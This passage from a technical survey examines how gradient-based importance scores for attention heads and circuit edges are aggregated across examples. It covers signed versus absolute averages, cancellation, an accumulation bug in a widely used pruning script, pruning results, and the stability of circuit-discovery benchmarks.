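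They also patch a smaller unit, a head at one token position, while Zhang and Wang give each head a single score. A whole-head score adds up the scores at all positions, so a positive contribution at one position can offset a negative one at another. The Pythia results therefore can't show how often this cancellation causes a whole-head score to miss an important head.

In a later comparison, Zhang and Wang report that GradDrop reduced the error for attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9%, but they tested their own version, so this 34% reduction is not evidence about the method as Kramár and colleagues defined it. Zhang and Wang describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes under the patch, whereas the original drops each layer in turn, regardless of its activations. They also list the same amount of computation for GradDrop as for a plain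 gradient score, while the original would need about 12.5 backward passes on this 24-layer model even with reuse. The original also averages absolute values, so its result has no sign and is not an estimate of the effect.

In the Gemma-2-9B test mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues patched 256 MLP neurons per layer from the top of the GradDrop ranking and compared the total error with that of a plain ranking using a similar number of patches.

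| Task | Error, plain ranking | Error, with GradDrop | Seconds per layer, plain | Seconds per layer, with GradDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 1.292% | 1.286% | 2.61 | 3.46 |
| Facts | 1.725% | 1.721% | 1.29 | 2.69 |
| Verb agreement | 0.909% | 0.898% | 1.67 | 2.62 |

GradDrop took 33% to 109% longer, and this test shows that it is a poor way to reduce overall error. The test provides little evidence about whether GradDrop finds rare false negatives, because the error is summed over all 14,336 neurons in a layer. Correcting one false negative would hardly change that total unless the neuron's effect was very large. For attention heads, Zhang and colleagues used only plain gradient scores.

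None of these studies reports a direct test, which would compare the plain and GradDrop rankings of head outputs alone with the heads' measured effects for each prompt pair. The test would also record the direct effect of every head that GradDrop recovered. In GPT-2 Small, measuring the total effects of whole heads would take only 144 patches per prompt pair.

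## Averaging signed scores and what absolute values add

Researchers often want one score per head for a whole dataset, so they have to combine scores from many examples. Let s_i be a head's gradient score for removal on example i, which is positive if the head helps the model there. Three ways to combine n of these scores are:

- signed mean = (Σ s_i) / n
- absolute signed mean = |Σ s_i| / n
- mean absolute score = (Σ |s_i|) / n

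The signed mean estimates how much removing the head on every example would raise the average loss. The absolute value of the signed mean keeps the size of that change but not its direction, so a harmful head can rank as high as a helpful one. The mean absolute score estimates the average size of the change in loss on each example, regardless of direction. For a head with scores of +2 and −2 on two examples, the three results are 0, 0 and 2.

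The absolute value of the mean score equals the mean absolute score when no two scores have opposite signs, and is smaller otherwise. The cancellation ratio, 1 − |Σ s_i| / Σ |s_i|, measures this gap as a fraction of the mean absolute score. It is 0 when all the signs agree and 1 when the scores cancel completely.

Michel and colleagues use the mean absolute score and call the absolute value "crucial" for preventing this cancellation. Later pruning methods build on this score or use similar ones. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) combines it with a measure of how evenly a head spreads its attention, and *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) uses the norms of query, key and value gradients, which are also never negative.

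Taking absolute values doesn't help with path cancellation. If opposing paths have reduced a head's score on one example to 0.1, its absolute value is still 0.1.

### Per token, per example or per batch

A language model has a loss for every token it predicts, so the score for one text is already a sum over predictions. Suppose a batch contains two texts with two predicted tokens each, and a head has these scores:

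| | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Text 2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |

Taking absolute values per token gives 3 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 7, or 1.75 per token. Taking them per text gives 2 + 1 = 3, or 0.75 per token. Taking one absolute value for the whole batch gives 1, or 0.25 per token. If a paper reports a "mean absolute score" without specifying where it takes the absolute value, the term could refer to any of these averages.

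"Per token" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to the token whose loss the researcher measures or to the position where the head writes its output. Splitting a score by output position takes no extra passes, but splitting it by predicted token takes a separate backward pass for each prediction, because the head's output at one position can affect all later predictions.

Michel and colleagues' formula takes the absolute value once per example, after summing over all positions. Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, take it per predicted token. For models that answer questions about images, they differentiate the loss on a single chosen token with respect to a gate on each head. They rank heads by absolute value but can also keep the signed scores, which distinguish heads that support the token from heads that oppose it.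 Their description places the gates after the layer's output matrix, which has already mixed the heads' outputs, but a gate must act before that mixing for its score to belong to one head.

### An error in a widely available script

Hugging Face, the company that maintains the Transformers software library, provides an example script called *run bertology*. The script adapts code from Michel and colleagues, and Hugging Face presents it as a way to compute their importance score. It takes the absolute value once per batch. This should match the published formula at the default batch size of one, but in larger batches, scores with opposite signs from different texts could cancel.

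But the script doesn't reset the gradient between batches. PyTorch, the software it runs on, adds each new gradient to the stored one unless the program clears it. A user pointed this out on Hugging Face's forum in *BERTology compute_heads_importance without zero grad*. The same problem appears in altsoph's *run prune gpt*, a version for GPT-2, which creates the gates once before its loop over the data and never clears their gradients. After k texts, the stored gradient is the signed sum of the first k, and the script adds the absolute value of that sum to the head's total:

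script total = |s₁| + |s₁ + s₂| + … + |s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n|

This brings back the cancellation that taking absolute values was supposed to prevent. The absolute values of the scores +1, −1, +1 and −1 add up to 4, but the script adds the absolute values of their running sums and gets 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. With the same scores in the order +1, +1, −1, −1, it gets 4. The result therefore depends on the order of the texts, which altsoph's version shuffles. Early texts also count for more, because the first gradient enters all n terms and the last enters only one.

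The error can reverse a ranking. Suppose one head scores 0.2 on each of 100 texts, while another head's scores vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. The second head has the higher mean absolute score, at about 0.24 compared with 0.2. But the script's totals, divided by 100, are 10.1 for the first head and about 1.6 for the second. The script therefore ranks the first head higher, as the absolute value of the mean signed score would. Clearing the gate gradients after each batch fixes the error.

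### A maximum inside each head

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, instead score each connection between two token positions separately. They multiply the attention weight by the gradient of the correct label's probability with respect to that weight, averaging that gradient over 20 steps as the layer's attention weights grow from zero to their normal values. A head's score on one example is its largest connection score, and its final score is the average of these maxima over examples.

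The gate score instead comes from adding up connection scores. With the values fixed, a head's output is proportional to its attention weights, so scaling all the weights has the same effect as scaling the output. If we use the ordinary gradient of the loss in place of the 20-step average, the connection scores add up exactly to the gate derivative. For example, three connections that contribute +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2 to the right answer have a sum of 0 and a maximum of 0.5. Ten connections that contribute +0.1 each have a sum of 1 and a maximum of 0.1.

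Taking the maximum over a head's connections prevents them from cancelling each other, which an absolute value taken per example cannot do. But it undervalues heads that work through many weak connections. It also gives almost no weight to a head that only makes the right answer less likely, since that head has no large positive connection.

### Why signed means can vanish for every head

On the data that a model was trained on, there is a general reason to expect signed means near zero. Let W be the head's slice of the output matrix. The head output is W multiplied by a weighted sum of values, so a gate ξ on the output has the same effect as multiplying W by ξ. By the chain rule, at ξ = 1,

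∂L/∂ξ = ⟨W, ∂L/∂W⟩

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries of the two matrices and adding the products. Averaging over the training data gives

E[∂L/∂ξ] = ⟨W, ∇E[L]⟩

where ∇E[L] is the gradient of the average loss with respect to W. Training changes W to lower this average loss. If training reaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, the right-hand side is zero for every head, however important the head is. Put differently, if making a head slightly stronger or weaker still lowered the average loss, training would have more to do.

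Most training also uses weight decay, which keeps weights small. In its simplest form, it adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖W‖² to the loss, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. At a stationary point of the loss plus the penalty, ∇E[L] = −λW, so

E[∂L/∂ξ] = −λ‖W‖²

The removal score has the opposite sign, so every head looks slightly helpful, and the signed mean ranks heads by the size of their weights. With λ = 0.0001, two heads with ‖W‖² of 100 and 400 have signed means of 0.01 and 0.04, regardless of their function. AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, applies weight decay separately from its gradient step, which changes how much each entry of W counts in the sum but not the sign of the result.

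Replacing the head output with a fixed vector, such as its average, gives the same average signed score as removing the head if the attention layer has a bias trained without weight decay. The bias adds the same vector at every position, so at a stationary point the gradients across positions sum to zero on average. Their dot products with any fixed vector therefore also sum to zero on average.

The derivation doesn't apply in several common situations. Training of large language models usually stops before reaching a stationary point. Even at a stationary point, the gradient is zero only on average over the training data, so a head can have a large signed mean on name-completion prompts if other text offsets it. The result also doesn't apply to metrics that training did not minimise, such as the logit difference, or to patching between matched prompts, where the replacement varies with the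 prompt.

For their fine-tuned BERT classifier, Michel and colleagues compute scores "over the training data or a subset thereof", where signed means should be closest to zero. For their translation model, they use separate sets of news text, so the derivation doesn't strictly apply.

"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" also rescales the scores in each layer so that their squares add up to 1. With signed means, this step could hide that all the scores in a layer were close to zero. If a layer had two heads with signed means of 0.001 and −0.002, rescaling would turn them into 0.45 and −0.89.

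### Removal can still matter

Removing a head can be harmful even when its signed scores average to zero. Suppose two equally common types of example have losses of (ξ − 1.5)² and (ξ − 0.5)², where ξ is the head's gate. The average loss is lowest at the gate's normal setting, ξ = 1, so the signed mean is zero there, but removing the head by setting ξ = 0 raises the average loss.

| Type of example | Loss with the head | Loss without it | Measured effect | Gradient score |
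|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ξ − 1.5)² | 0.25 | 2.25 | +2 | +1 |
| (ξ − 0.5)² | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 1.25 | +1 | 0 |

Removing the head raises the average loss from 0.25 to 1.25, but the signed mean of the gradient scores is zero. This cancellation across examples is spurious because the gradient scores have opposite signs, while the measured effects are +2 and 0 and do not offset each other.

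What the signed mean misses here is curvature. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, uses the same kind of second-order estimate as Zhang and Wang, averaged over examples. If g is the gradient, the expected cost of replacing part of a network is

E[gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ]

At a stationary point, the first term averages to zero when a component is removed, but the second usually doesn't. Asiaee also considers the stricter case in which the gradient is zero on every example. The mean absolute score would then be zero too, and only curvature could rank the components. If the curvature is the same everywhere, the components whose activations vary least are the safest to replace with their average activation. Asiaee tested these ideas on individual units in image classifiers, not on attention heads.

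### What absolute values cost

Absolute values stop opposing scores from cancelling, but they also stop random variation from averaging out. If a head's scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is

E|s| = σ√(2/π) e^(−μ²/(2σ²)) + μ[1 − 2Φ(−μ/σ)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. When σ is small compared with μ, the result is close to |μ|. When μ is zero, it is about 0.8σ. This is the noise floor: a head with no average effect still gets a score of 0.8σ.

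The table compares the expected results for a steady head, whose scores have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and an erratic head, whose scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Aggregate | Steady head | Erratic head |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute score, any number of examples | 0.202 | 0.239 |
| Absolute signed mean, 1 example | 0.202 | 0.239 |
| Absolute signed mean, 100 examples | 0.200 | 0.024 |
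| Absolute signed mean, 10,000 examples | 0.200 | 0.002 |

The erratic head has the higher mean absolute score, and collecting more data doesn't change this. A researcher who prunes the lowest-scoring heads would therefore remove the steady head first. By the first-order estimate, that would raise the average loss by 0.2, while removing the erratic head would leave it unchanged.

Taking the absolute value inflates the steady head's score by only 1%, but the erratic head's whole score comes from variation. The distortion is therefore greatest for heads with weak average effects, the heads pruning is supposed to find. Subtracting the same constant from every score wouldn't correct it, because σ differs between heads.

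The floor also depends on when the researcher takes the absolute value. If the erratic head's scores are for single tokens and vary independently, taking the absolute value of each score gives a floor of 0.239. Averaging the signed scores over a 128-token text before taking the absolute value lowers the floor to 0.021. The drop would probably be smaller in real text, where neighbouring tokens are related.

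Averaging before taking the absolute value can also hide a real pattern. Suppose a two-sided head scores +0.3 on half the examples and −0.3 on the other half, perhaps because it helps with questions and interferes with statements. Its signed mean is zero, like the erratic head's, but its mean absolute score is 0.3. Absolute values are meant to keep heads like this from being missed. However, the erratic head's mean absolute score of 0.239 is not much lower, so this measure alone is little help in telling the two apart.

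### What counts as noise

Each gradient is exact, so with dropout switched off, running the same example twice gives the same score, apart from rounding. The "noise" in the erratic head's scores is variation between examples, which can come from two sources.

Approximation error is one thing that absolute values add to a head's mean score. If removing a head never changes the loss, its mean absolute score should be zero, but if its gradient scores have normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3, it is 0.239.

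The other is real variation that is unrelated to the researcher's question. For example, the researcher might want to know how the model detects that a name is repeated, but a head might slightly raise or lower the loss depending on which names a prompt contains. In that case, 0.239 accurately measures the head's typical effect.

Removing the head on a sample of examples and measuring the change in loss on each would show which source dominates. If the measured effects are all close to zero, the variation is mostly approximation error. If they match the gradient scores, the variation is real. It then matters little to someone who wants to keep the average loss low, but it may matter a lot to someone explaining a single prediction.

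### Alternatives to a single average

Any better summary needs the individual scores, but a gate shared across a batch gives only their sum. A simple solution is to give each example its own copy of the gates. The examples don't affect one another, so a single backward pass from the summed loss gives a separate derivative for each one. For GPT-2 Small and 1,000 examples, this produces only 144,000 numbers.

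The table summarizes the three heads' scores on 100 examples in several ways. The grouped score averages the signed scores within each type of example, here 50 questions and 50 statements, then averages the absolute values of those two averages.

| Summary | Steady head | Erratic head | Two-sided head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mean absolute score | 0.202 | 0.239 | 0.300 |
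| Mean squared score | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Share of positive scores | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| Grouped score | 0.200 | 0.034 | 0.300 |

Reporting the mean and standard deviation together is the easiest improvement. Dividing the standard deviation by √n gives the standard error, so with 100 examples the steady head's mean is 0.2 ± 0.01 and the erratic head's is 0 ± 0.03. This clearly identifies the steady head but can't separate the erratic head from the two-sided head, because those two have the same mean and standard deviation.

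Squaring the scores doesn't solve the problem, because the mean square equals μ² + σ² and so increases with variation even more than the mean absolute score does. It is also more sensitive to outliers. In a set of 100 examples, a single score of 10 adds 0.1 to the mean absolute score but 1 to the mean square.

Squaring has one theoretical advantage. If a model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the next token, the mean square of the per-token gate derivative equals the average curvature with respect to the gate, a standard result about Fisher information. Half the mean square then estimates the rise in loss from removing the head, which a signed mean of zero misses. If the scores above are per token, this estimate is 0.045 for both the erratic head and the two-sided head. No real model meets the condition exactly, and removing a head is a large change for a second-order estimate.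 Still, the result means that variation in the scores can predict a real rise in average loss, even when the researcher sees no pattern in it.

Grouping examples by condition is the only method in the table that brings out the two-sided head while keeping the erratic head's score low, but it works only if the researcher picks the right condition. If the groups are unrelated to questions and statements, the two-sided head's scores cancel within each group and its grouped score falls to nearly zero. Taking one absolute value per batch has this weakness, since it amounts to grouping the examples at random. Small groups also raise the noise floor. With 20 groups of five examples, the erratic head's grouped score would be 0.107.

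The researcher must also choose the groups before looking at the scores. Sorting the erratic head's examples by the sign of their scores would produce two groups with averages of about +0.239 and −0.239, which would make the head look two-sided.

A sign-consistency test checks whether a head's scores have the same sign more often than chance would explain. If positive and negative scores were equally likely, more than 60 of 100 independent examples would share a sign only about 3.5% of the time. The steady head passes easily, while the two-sided head fails on the full set but passes within each group.

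The sign test ignores the size of the scores, so a head that scores 0.001 on every example passes perfectly. It can also give the wrong sign for a head's average effect. If a head scores +3 on 10% of examples and −0.1 on the rest, 90% of its scores are negative, but its signed mean is 0.21, so it helps on average. The signed mean and the share of positive scores are more informative together than either is alone. Resampling the examples to test whether the sign of the mean is stable does take the size of the scores into account.

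None of these summaries corrects an error that recurs across examples. In the earlier case with two curved losses, every example of the second type has a gradient score of −1, although removing the head has no effect on those examples. Because their scores are identical, they pass a sign test and have a standard error of zero. Only measuring the effect of removal on some of those examples would reveal the error.

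## Pruning, resampling and benchmark tests of signed and absolute scores

Signed and absolute averages can rank the same heads very differently, so the choice between them should matter when researchers prune a model by score. In 2019, Michel and colleagues used the mean absolute score to prune two models. One was their English–French translation model, with 288 heads (16 in each of six layers for each of three kinds of attention). The other was BERT, a language model with 144 heads, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They removed 10% of the heads at a time, starting with the lowest scores, without retraining.

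The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40%, or about 58 heads in each case, with no noticeable drop in performance. Both models deteriorated sharply when more heads were pruned. On other tasks, BERT could lose 50% to 60% of its heads.

The score became more useful as training went on. In a smaller German–English model, Michel and colleagues found that after one or two passes through the training data, quality fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that all heads mattered about equally. After ten passes, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the original quality.

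They also pruned heads in order of measured effect, using the change in translation quality or accuracy when each head is removed alone. The gradient ranking gave better results. This is surprising, because the measured effects are exact and came from the same test data on which they evaluated the pruned models. However, the two rankings differ in several ways:

- The measured ranking uses signed changes, while the gradient ranking uses absolute values.
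- The measured ranking uses translation quality or accuracy, while the gradient ranking uses the loss. Accuracy changes only when an answer flips, so it says little about most heads.
- Single removals miss heads that back each other up, since removing either one alone does little harm.

We therefore can't credit the better result to absolute values. Michel and colleagues call the absolute value "crucial", but no table or figure in their paper compares it with a signed mean. The claim is plausible, particularly for BERT, because signed means should be closest to zero on training data. A direct test would compute per-example gradients once, rank the heads by both the signed mean and the mean absolute value, and prune the model by each ranking. It would need no extra backward passes.

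### Pruning with gradient norms

More recent pruning work also doesn't compare signed and absolute scores. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) multiplies the average sizes of a head's query, key and value gradients, removes the head with the lowest product, and recomputes all the scores before removing the next. It measures the size of each gradient separately for every sentence before averaging, so gradients from different sentences can't cancel.

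| Model | Task | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Financial sentiment | 117 of 144 | 96.8% | 90.1% |
| ALBERT | Sentence inference | 3 of 12 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa | Tweet sentiment | 245 of 384 | 87.8% | 86.4% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Language identification | 105 of 144 | 99.7% | 91.0% |

ALBERT uses the same 12 heads in every layer, so removing three of them affects the whole model.

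*Greedy-Gnorm* generally did better than random pruning and than a ranking by attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. Removing the highest-scoring heads first made accuracy collapse quickly, so the scores do carry information about importance. But the entropy ranking was computed only once, while *Greedy-Gnorm* updated its scores after every removal. The experiments include neither a signed version nor Michel and colleagues' score, so they can't separate the benefit of a score that never cancels from the benefit of updating it.

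The score is also based on the gradient of the size of the model's output rather than its loss. A large gradient means only that the output is sensitive to the head's weights, which is different from the effect of removing the head.

### Cancellation across 120 prompt pairs

Kramár and colleagues tested directly for cancellation across examples by patching attention components in Pythia models on the 120 name-completion pairs and computing each component's cancellation ratio from the measured effects. Any cancellation they found therefore comes from effects that have opposite signs on different prompts, not from an error in the gradient. They describe it as frequent, and plot the ratio by model size and by the total size of a component's effects instead of giving a single number. The components again include queries, keys and values, so the results are not specific to whole heads.

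A cancellation ratio is easier to interpret alongside the spread of the effects. If a component's effects follow a normal distribution, the two are related as follows.

| Standard deviation divided by size of mean | Share of effects with the less common sign | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.70 |

A component whose true mean is zero would have an average ratio of about 0.91 over 120 independent pairs, because positive and negative scores in a finite sample rarely cancel completely.

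The ratio also determines how much a gradient error can distort the signed mean. If every score is off by at most a fraction ε of the true effect, then

relative error of signed mean ≤ ε / (1 − cancellation ratio)

Suppose a head has an effect of +1.0 on 60 pairs and −0.8 on the other 60. Its true mean is 0.1 and its cancellation ratio is 0.89, so errors can grow up to ninefold. If the gradient is exact on the first 60 pairs but gives −1.0 on the others, the signed mean is zero. This is the same amplification as in path cancellation, with examples in place of paths. The amplification requires errors that are consistently biased in one direction, since independent errors would mostly average out.

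Kramár and colleagues say they average absolute scores because of this combination of cancellation and imprecise estimates. They leave a proper ablation to measure how many false negatives the absolute values prevent outside the scope of their paper.

Their description of the target is also inconsistent. The main text defines a component's importance as the absolute value of its average effect, while an appendix says that they average the absolute values of the effects. For the head above, the first definition gives 0.1 and the second gives 0.9. A mean absolute gradient score near 0.9 would be a large overestimate under the first definition but correct under the second. When effects change sign between prompts, what counts as a false positive or a false negative therefore depends on which definition the experiments used. The two definitions agree for a single prompt pair.

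### A benchmark that uses both kinds of ranking

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) report more detailed figures on sign stability for edges in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. They worked with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which tests methods for finding circuits. They scored edges with a gradient averaged over several points between the two prompts, then built circuits of different sizes from the scores.

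The benchmark measures faithfulness, the circuit's performance relative to the full model's, where 1 is a perfect match. It summarises faithfulness across circuit sizes with two metrics. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better.

For example, suppose four edges contribute +3, −2.5, +2 and −0.5 to the logit difference. If the contributions are additive, the full model has a logit difference of 2. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits built from the top edges in each ranking.

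| Edges kept | Ranked by signed score | Ranked by absolute score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average faithfulness | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| Average distance from 1 | 0.81 | 0.38 |

Ranking edges by signed score adds the helpful edges first and gives the higher average. Ranking them by absolute score also adds harmful edges early, which keeps the circuit closer to the full model. The benchmark uses signed scores for CPR and absolute scores for CMD because neither ranking suits both measures.

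Absolute ranking can still add too many harmful edges, as the two-edge circuit shows. To limit this, Nikankin and colleagues reserved a share of the places for positive edges. This reduced CMD from 0.041 to 0.022 on the name task in GPT-2. However, it improved results in only three of the six combinations of model and task they tested, even though they tuned the share for each one.

The benchmark's absolute score is the absolute value of the signed mean over the data, so an edge that helps on half the examples and harms equally on the other half scores zero. The benchmark therefore compares the signed mean with its absolute value, and does not test the mean absolute score that Michel and colleagues recommend.

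### Keeping only edges with a stable sign

Nikankin and colleagues found that some of these averages change sign from one sample of the data to another. Across ten samples, 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 on the name task and 6.5% of edges in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions had both positive and negative scores, excluding edges with average scores very close to zero. Since each score is an average over a sample, signs probably vary much more between single examples.

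They then used bootstrapping to remove unstable edges. From N examples, they drew N at random with replacement, recomputed every edge's score, and repeated this ten times. They kept an edge if a confidence interval around its average score lay entirely on one side of a threshold. The table compares the results with those of the benchmark's usual selection method on the validation data.

| Model and task | CPR, all edges | CPR, stable edges | CMD, all edges | CMD, stable edges |
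|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5, names | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2, names | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2, science questions | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

Filtering raised CPR in all six cases but worsened CMD in four. Nikankin and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possibility is that the unstable edges matter together even though each has little effect, so a circuit without them can perform well but can't reproduce the full model's behaviour.

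The gains in CPR were less reliable on new data. For the test set, Nikankin and colleagues combined filtering with an optimiser that finds the set of edges with the highest total score. In GPT-2, this raised CPR by 0.25 on the validation data but by only 0.02 on the test data, and it lowered CPR in two of the six cases. The optimiser found circuits with much higher total scores than the usual method did, but they were not much more faithful. The researchers take this as a sign that the scores don't match the edges' true importance closely enough.

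Filtering by sign removes two-sided edges because their signed means change sign between resamples. The same edges would rank highly by mean absolute score.

### Why the confidence interval is too narrow

For each edge, let μ be the average score over τ bootstrap samples and σ the standard deviation of those τ scores. Nikankin and colleagues calculate the 95% interval as

μ ± 1.96 σ/√τ

Each of the τ scores is already an average over N examples, so their spread, σ, estimates the standard error, and the interval should be about μ ± 1.96σ. Dividing σ by the square root of the sample size would be correct if σ were the spread of individual examples.

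Dividing by √τ gives the uncertainty from using only τ bootstrap samples instead of infinitely many. A researcher can make this uncertainty as small as they like by running more bootstraps, without collecting new data. With 1,000 bootstraps, almost every edge would pass, however few examples the researcher had.

With τ = 10, the interval is about 3.2 times too narrow. It extends 0.62 standard errors on either side of the average, so it covers the true value less than half the time rather than 95% of the time. If the threshold is zero, an edge with no average effect passes the filter more than half the time. Nikankin and colleagues do not give the threshold, and a higher one would remove more of these edges.

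The filter therefore removes the least stable edges, but the remaining edges may still have unreliable signs. The results above don't show how a correct 95% interval would perform. Such an interval would remove more edges, which might raise CPR further or make CMD even worse.

### Variation between examples

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, separated variation in the true effects from variation added by the gradient. They measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small on each input, on the name task and on a task of predicting a later year, and compared these effects with gradient scores. The standard deviation of an edge's exact effects was often about half their mean, while the standard deviation of its gradient scores was often larger than their mean.

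If the effects were normally distributed, the exact effects would rarely change sign and their cancellation ratio would be about 0.01, while the ratio for the gradient scores would be above 0.14. Much of the cancellation between examples would then come from the gradient approximation. By contrast, Kramár and colleagues found that measured effects often cancel, but they studied attention components in Pythia, and a typical edge can be stable even if many others are not.

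Méloux and colleagues conclude that the gradient adds noise. Path cancellation or saturation could also explain their data by shrinking the mean score, since the gradient scores generally had both a smaller mean and a smaller standard deviation than the exact effects. For example, if the exact effects have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the gradient scores have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.35, the gradient scores vary less in absolute terms but more relative to their mean.

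An average can be reliable even when scores vary between examples. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average of 100 independent examples has a standard error of 10% of the mean, and its sign is almost certain.

The circuits changed a lot when Méloux and colleagues resampled the data. They drew 100 bootstrap samples for GPT-2 Small and two Llama-3.2 models on three tasks and built a circuit from each sample. They then compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56, at which two circuits of 20 edges would share about 14.

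Part of this instability comes from selecting edges with a cut-off. A tiny change in score, without any change of sign, can move an edge from just above the cut-off to below it. The effect is more noticeable in small circuits, and several of the Llama circuits had fewer than ten edges. Replacing one edge in a six-edge circuit lowers the Jaccard index to 0.71. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8.

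They also combined the scores by taking the median instead of the sum. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Overlap is the Jaccard index with a reference circuit, which is the most typical of seven circuits they found with different settings.

| Task | Overlap, sum | Overlap, median | Circuit error, sum | Circuit error, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
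| Names | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. Switching between the sum and the median changed which edges the method chose, but the error stayed the same to two decimal places. A test of faithfulness alone could therefore miss this difference. Both keep the signs, so this experiment doesn't test absolute values either.

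### From edges to heads

The sign of a head's plain gradient score can be unstable even when the signs of its outgoing edge scores are stable. The head's score is the sum of those edge scores, and when positive and negative scores cancel, the sum can be small compared with how much the edge scores vary.

Suppose a head has two outgoing edges with average scores of +2.0 and −1.9, and each score varies independently between examples with a standard deviation of 0.2. Neither score realistically changes sign. But the head's total has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.28, so it is negative on about 36% of examples. Path cancellation has therefore caused cancellation across examples. The head's mean absolute score would be about 0.24, which is higher than its signed mean but still far below the size of either edge's score.

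Conversely, two edges can both change sign often while their sum stays steady, if one rises whenever the other falls. So we can't work out from the 9.1% and 6.5% figures how many heads have unstable signs.

Some direct evidence suggests that the effects of removing a head carry over between datasets. Michel and colleagues removed single heads from both of their models and compared the effects on two test sets per model, one of them from a different kind of text. The correlation was above 0.5, but many heads could still affect the two sets differently, especially since most removals had little effect on either.

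In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested how consistently the same components are selected across examples. They scored heads and whole MLP layers in five models on six tasks, with 1,000 examples per task, and selected the top 10% of components for each example. They then measured what share of these components were also selected for at least half of the examples. The median share was 89% with integrated gradients and 78% with relevance patching, which modifies the backward pass. For single MLP neurons, the figures were about 4% and 5%.

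The high consistency figures are weaker evidence about heads than they appear. In the two Gemma-2 models, MLP layers made up 94% and 99% of the components that recurred under integrated gradients. Each of these models has 26 MLP layers, and the top 10% of its 234 components is about 23. If all 23 were MLP layers, any two examples would share at least 20 of them, or 87%, so consistency would be high regardless of what the heads did.

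Consistency also doesn't show that a ranking is correct. Li and Subramani found that the two scoring methods, each fairly consistent on its own, chose different components for the same task, with a Jaccard index of 0.23. With integrated gradients, removing the components chosen for one task hurt performance on other tasks almost as much as on that one, so many of them probably do general processing that every prompt requires. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, only three of which were heads.

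### Consistency weighting in Spectral Circuit Analysis

Spectral Circuit Analysis includes consistency in the score itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, designed it to rank heads without a second, altered prompt. It uses gradients with respect to each head's value and output matrices, and has three steps:

1. For each of 100 examples, average the gradients over five paraphrases. This keeps the signs, so that variation due only to wording tends to cancel.
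2. Within each layer's attention heads, find the main directions along which the 100 gradients lie, keeping enough directions to account for 95% of their total squared length.
3. Calculate each head's share of these directions and multiply it by the layer's consistency.

If ĝᵢ is the layer's gradient on example i, scaled to length 1, the consistency over N examples is

‖(1/N) Σ ĝᵢ‖

This is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 0 if half point one way and half the opposite way. The directions in step 2 ignore sign, since a gradient and its negative lie along the same line. Gradients from different examples can therefore cancel in the method's weight, but not in the share it is combined with.

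However, the weight is the same for every head in a layer, so it can't distinguish a steady head from a two-sided one in that layer. For example, an idealised layer might have 12 heads with gradients of equal size. Eleven have the same gradient on every example, while the twelfth's reverses sign on half of them. The layer's consistency is 0.96, so the weight hardly changes any score. Step 2 finds two directions, one that the eleven steady heads share and one that belongs entirely to the two-sided head. The method counts both directions equally, which gives the two-sided head a score eleven times that of each steady head. This may help find heads whose role changes between examples, but a consistency weight would be expected to lower their scores.

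In GPT-2 Small, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues patched the top-ranked heads together and measured how quickly performance changed as they added more. On six tasks, their ranking did about as well as rankings based on gradient patching scores, and sometimes better. On the name task, its top ten heads all belonged to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues identified.

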